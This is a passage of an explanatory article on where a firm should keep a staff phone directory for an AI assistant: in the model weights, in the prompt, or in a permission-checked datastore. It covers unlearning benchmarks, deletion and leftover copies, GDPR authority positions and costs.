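The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each model from its original behaviour by comparing its next-token probabilities on 100 ordinary prompts before and after. Memorizing more facts changed these probabilities more, especially in small models, while learning to query the database hardly changed them. A firm that trains an assistant on its directory might therefore find that the assistant also writes letters differently.

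The directory has 20,000 facts, one phone number and one address for each person, which is more than the number at which the larger models began to decline. It also holds more information, about 488,000 bits compared with about 390,000 for the largest set of invented facts, which averaged 7.8 bits each. Nobody has tested whether the damage depends on the number of facts or on the information in them, but by either measure there seems to be some risk.

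Training models to do lookups was sometimes slightly unstable, and stopping early helped prevent a loss of other abilities. The questions followed fixed templates, so the experiment doesn't show how well either kind of model would handle a colleague's own wording.

### Correcting an entry

An administrator can correct Doris's number in the datastore, or in the directory that a program copies into the prompt, and the next answer will use the new one. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that changes in access rights can take effect just as quickly.

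A model with the directory in its weights keeps giving the old number until somebody retrains it. Suppose 2 percent of the 10,000 people change their number each month and the firm retrains at the end of every month. By then, 200 numbers are out of date, and the average over the month is about 100, or 1 percent of the directory. The model may give the outdated numbers with as much confidence as the correct ones, because it learned both in the same way.

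The firm also has to decide which model to retrain. If it continues training the current one on sentences with Doris's new number, the old number may remain in the weights, and the model may still give it when someone asks in a way the new sentences don't cover. Retraining the original model on the corrected directory is safer. This removes the old entry's influence completely, unless the original model had already learned the old number from the web.

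Phone companies reassign numbers, so a model that has memorized Doris's old number may cause trouble for the number's new owner by sending them her callers.

### What unlearning has to achieve

Retraining without Doris's data is practical when a firm has fine-tuned a model on its own directory. It is much harder for a company that trained a large model on much of the web, because that training takes far more computation and another removal request may arrive the next day. Unlearning is an attempt to change the finished model so that it behaves as if her data had never been in the training set.

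This is a stricter aim than making the model stop giving her number. A model that had never seen the number might invent one or say it didn't know. If the changed model produced nonsense only when someone mentioned Doris Pettifer, an observer could tell that she had asked for removal. Unlearning also has to leave everyone else's data and the model's general abilities intact.

TOFU, a benchmark that Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests this with 200 fictional authors and 20 questions about each. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can be sure that a model knew nothing about them beforehand. In the version that removes 5 percent of the data, the test works as follows:

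1. Train a model on all 4,000 questions and answers.
2. Train a second copy of the original model on only 3,800 of them, leaving out ten authors. This copy, the retain model, shows how a model behaves if it has never seen those ten.
3. Apply the unlearning method to the first model to remove the ten authors.
4. Compare the result with the retain model.

The benchmark gives two scores, model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines the quality of the model's answers with the probability it gives to correct answers, both on their own and relative to wrong ones. It covers the remaining fictional authors, real authors and facts about the world. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retain model on the removed authors. A low p-value means the two models clearly behave differently, and researchers usually count a value above 0.05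 as success.

A value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference, and a small test can miss one. The test also measures average behaviour over 200 questions, so the result might hardly change if the model still gave one author's details exactly. Revealing a real person's private address in this way would be a serious failure.

Unlearning methods change the weights in different ways. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make answers about the removed authors less likely. This can easily damage the rest of the model, so gradient difference also trains on the data the model should retain. Other methods train the model to give a neutral reply. Negative preference optimization (NPO), one of the strongest methods on TOFU, treats the unwanted answers as examples to avoid and changes the weights in a more controlled way than gradient ascent does.

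### Deleting facts from a database

Zhao and colleagues used TOFU to compare NPO with deleting entries from a database. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on annotated Wikipedia text to make lookups, then fine-tuned it on the TOFU questions and answers, in which GPT-4o had marked the facts. They masked the values of these facts during training. To make the system forget the ten authors, they deleted those authors' entries and left the weights unchanged.

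Deleting the entries from the datastore passed the forget-quality test with no loss of utility. NPO reduced the model's utility and weakened its answers about authors it should have remembered. Other methods either failed to remove the authors or badly damaged the model. Deletion also needed neither further training nor the rest of the training data.

The comparison favours the database in some respects. GPT-4o annotated the whole data set, and the researchers assumed that the database contained every fact in it. An annotator working on real emails would miss some. The model was also trained from the beginning to look these facts up, while NPO had to remove facts that ordinary training had put in the weights. The test therefore supports designing a system for deletion before training it, but doesn't show that a company can add a database to an existing model and then delete what the model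 has already memorized.

Some of the scores aren't directly comparable either, because Zhao and colleagues calculated the lookup model's probabilities only on parts of the annotated text but used the original answers for the other models. The word-overlap scores don't have this problem.

Tests with the database switched off suggest that some facts may remain in the weights. The factual accuracy of the biographies fell for all four lookup models, but two of them still scored higher than an ordinary model of the same design. The smallest lookup model scored 14.9 without its database, compared with 10.7 for the ordinary version. Lucky guesses may explain the higher scores, but the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the facts are gone from the weights.

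### Copies that deletion misses

Deleting Doris's entry from the datastore removes only that copy of her number. If the firm also fine-tuned a model on old emails that contained the number, the model may still produce it. A search may also find her number in another record, such as a list of emergency contacts or an email she signed. Zhao and colleagues' test avoided this problem because they built the database from a known set of questions and answers.

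Other copies result from running the system:

- A backup from last week still contains her entry. If the datastore fails and the firm restores the backup, her number returns.
- A cache may hold the answer to an earlier question about her, or the model's saved keys and values for a prompt that included her line.
- A log may contain full prompts and answers. A firm that keeps logs to find out who requested Doris's number may therefore store the number again each time.
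- Saved conversations and notes may contain the number, and so may the records of another company that runs the model.

The firm can reduce the number of copies in advance. Its logs can record who looked up which entry without including the digits. The cache can discard answers after an hour, and backups can expire after a fixed period. After restoring a backup, the firm has to repeat every deletion made since that backup, so it needs to keep a list of deletions.

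The list shouldn't contain the deleted phone numbers. Replacing each number with a hash, a code that a program computes from it, offers little protection. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that can hash a billion of them a second could try them all in ten seconds. A random record number is safer, as long as the firm doesn't keep a separate table that links it to Doris.

To check a deletion, the firm could ask the assistant for Doris's number in several wordings, with retrieval on and then off. If the number appears only with retrieval on, another record or a cache probably still contains it. If it also appears with retrieval off and the caches empty, the model has probably memorized it. If the number never appears, the evidence is weaker, because a different wording might still produce it.

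### Whether weights contain personal data

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to give them a copy of their personal data, to correct it and, in many circumstances, to delete it. These rights clearly apply to a datastore or prompt that contains Doris's name and number. Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether they also apply to a model's weights.

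In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued that a language model stores no personal data. It concluded that merely storing the model isn't processing such data, and that people can't demand correction or deletion of the model itself. They can still make such demands about a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Training also has to comply with the law, but in its view, a violation during training doesn't make it unlawful for someone else to use the finished model.

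A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also occur in other words. HmbBfDI argues that the model's weights represent only general relationships between such tokens. It contrasts the tokens with identifiers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, whose purpose is to identify a particular person or thing.

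This argument is less convincing for a phone number that a model has memorized. A text file also consists of common characters, and it contains Doris's number because ten of them appear in a particular order. Weights that make the same ten digits highly likely after her name preserve that order too. In response to a similar comparison with encryption, HmbBfDI points out that no key can restore all of a model's training text, but Doris's complaint concerns only one line of that text.

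On extraction, the authority also says that a correct-looking detail may be a coincidence, that attacks need expertise and access to the training data to confirm the result, and that some may be illegal. Under the court's decisions, a means of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort. These are reasonable objections to treating every successful laboratory attack as proof. But chance is a poor explanation when a model gives a random ten-digit number correctly and the prompt contains no clue to it, and a person can often check a phone number by calling it. HmbBfDI was also writing mainly about attacks on fine-tuned models. Houliston and colleagues' models, by contrast, gave exact facts in reply to ordinary questions because the researchers had trained them to. A firm that trains a model on its directory in the same way would struggle to argue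 that getting a number out takes disproportionate effort.

Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position at the request of the Irish authority. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data can't be considered anonymous in all cases. Authorities have to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be very unlikely:

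- that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model, including by methods that give only probable answers;
- that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, "intentionally or not".

The assessment must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Developers can support a claim of anonymity with documents that show, for example, how they limited personal data in training and how well the model resists attacks. The opinion's summary says that the likelihood should be "insignificant" but gives no percentage, which leaves room for disagreement about results such as those of Luo and colleagues, whose models gave correct phone numbers in 0.23 percent of tests, mostly with strong clues in the prompt. A model that reliably outputs one person's unusual number may have a very low average rate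 and still expose that person's number.

The words "intentionally or not" are important for people like Fernando, whose callers were not trying to attack a chatbot. If his number came from the training text, an ordinary question about a pharmacy was enough to obtain it. If the model invented the digits, his case is not evidence of what its weights contain, although it still gave strangers his real number.

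The EDPB also disagrees with Hamburg about unlawfully trained models. If such a model still contains personal data and another company uses it, authorities should consider whether that company appropriately checked how the developer trained it. If the developer itself uses the model, the effect of the earlier violation depends on the case. The opinion treats the use of such a model as outside the GDPR only if the developer has made the model anonymous and the use involves no personal data.

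Companies often justify training on personal data by a "legitimate interest". According to the opinion, they then have to show, among other things, that there is no less intrusive way to achieve their purpose. A firm that trains a model on 10,000 phone numbers so that staff can look them up would have difficulty showing this, because an ordinary database allows the same lookups without putting the numbers in the weights.

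Other German authorities have been more cautious than Hamburg's. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that an October 2024 paper from the Baden-Württemberg authority says numbers used to represent data may identify a person. The paper also says providers must assess whether others could receive personal data in a system's output. When Germany's federal data protection authority opened a consultation on AI models in July 2025, it said that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025).

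HmbBfDI noted in 2024 that the Court of Justice had not ruled on the question, and neither a discussion paper nor an EDPB opinion can replace such a ruling. The opinion is the safer guide for a firm choosing a design in late 2026 because it is more recent than Hamburg's paper and states the authorities' joint position. A firm following it can't assume that weights contain no personal data and needs evidence about the particular model.

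### False facts about real people

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which has led to complaints about statements that a model apparently made up. In April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that blocking it would also block other information about the person. In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint in Norway for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The answer also included true details, such as his home town.

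Any rule that depends on finding a stored fact is hard to apply to these cases. The wrong date may not appear in the training text, just as there may be no record of Fernando's number. HmbBfDI's approach has the advantage of letting people challenge the output without first proving that the weights contain it. The company then has to prevent the false answer, whatever its cause.

If a person supplies their correct date of birth, the system can look it up in a datastore and use it instead of the model's guess. But the company then has to store that date, and someone who complained about a false detail may not want to provide the correct one. Making the chatbot say that it doesn't know the date requires less personal data, though the company still needs the person's name to recognise the question.

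### The directory in each place

Huang and colleagues' attacks on kNN-LMs showed that keeping records outside the model doesn't by itself make them private. The table therefore applies to a datastore behind a login, with a program that checks each employee's permissions before it searches.

It also assumes that the firm answers 1,000 questions a day and pays $1 for every million tokens the model reads. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as reading, so training on 1,000 sentences about each person, or 200 million tokens in total, would cost about $600. If the firm retrains once a month, that adds 2 cents to each of 30,000 questions. Sending all 10,000 entries in the prompt costs 20 cents per question, although reusing saved keys and values can reduce this. A lookup adds fewer than 100 tokens for the request and the record. These costs leave out staff time, the database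 and the rest of the conversation.

| | Weights | Whole directory in the prompt | Datastore with permission checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Can be high after many varied exposures, but the model may invent digits for entries it can't recall | Usually exact, with a higher risk of errors in such a long prompt | Exact if the record is current and the search finds the right person |
| Added cost per question | About 2 cents with monthly retraining | About 20 cents | About a hundredth of a cent or less |
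| Time to correct an entry | Up to a month, plus training time | By the next question | By the next question |
| Deletion | Retrain from the original model; unlearning may leave traces or damage other abilities | Remove the line, then clear saved prompts and logs | Delete the record, then clear caches, logs, backups and other copies |
| Per-user access | A separate model for each level of access | A separate version of the directory for each level of access | A check for every request and field |
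| Main route of leakage | Anyone who can query or copy the model may recover memorized entries | A user gets the model to repeat other people's entries | Wrong permissions, or an authorised user who copies many entries |
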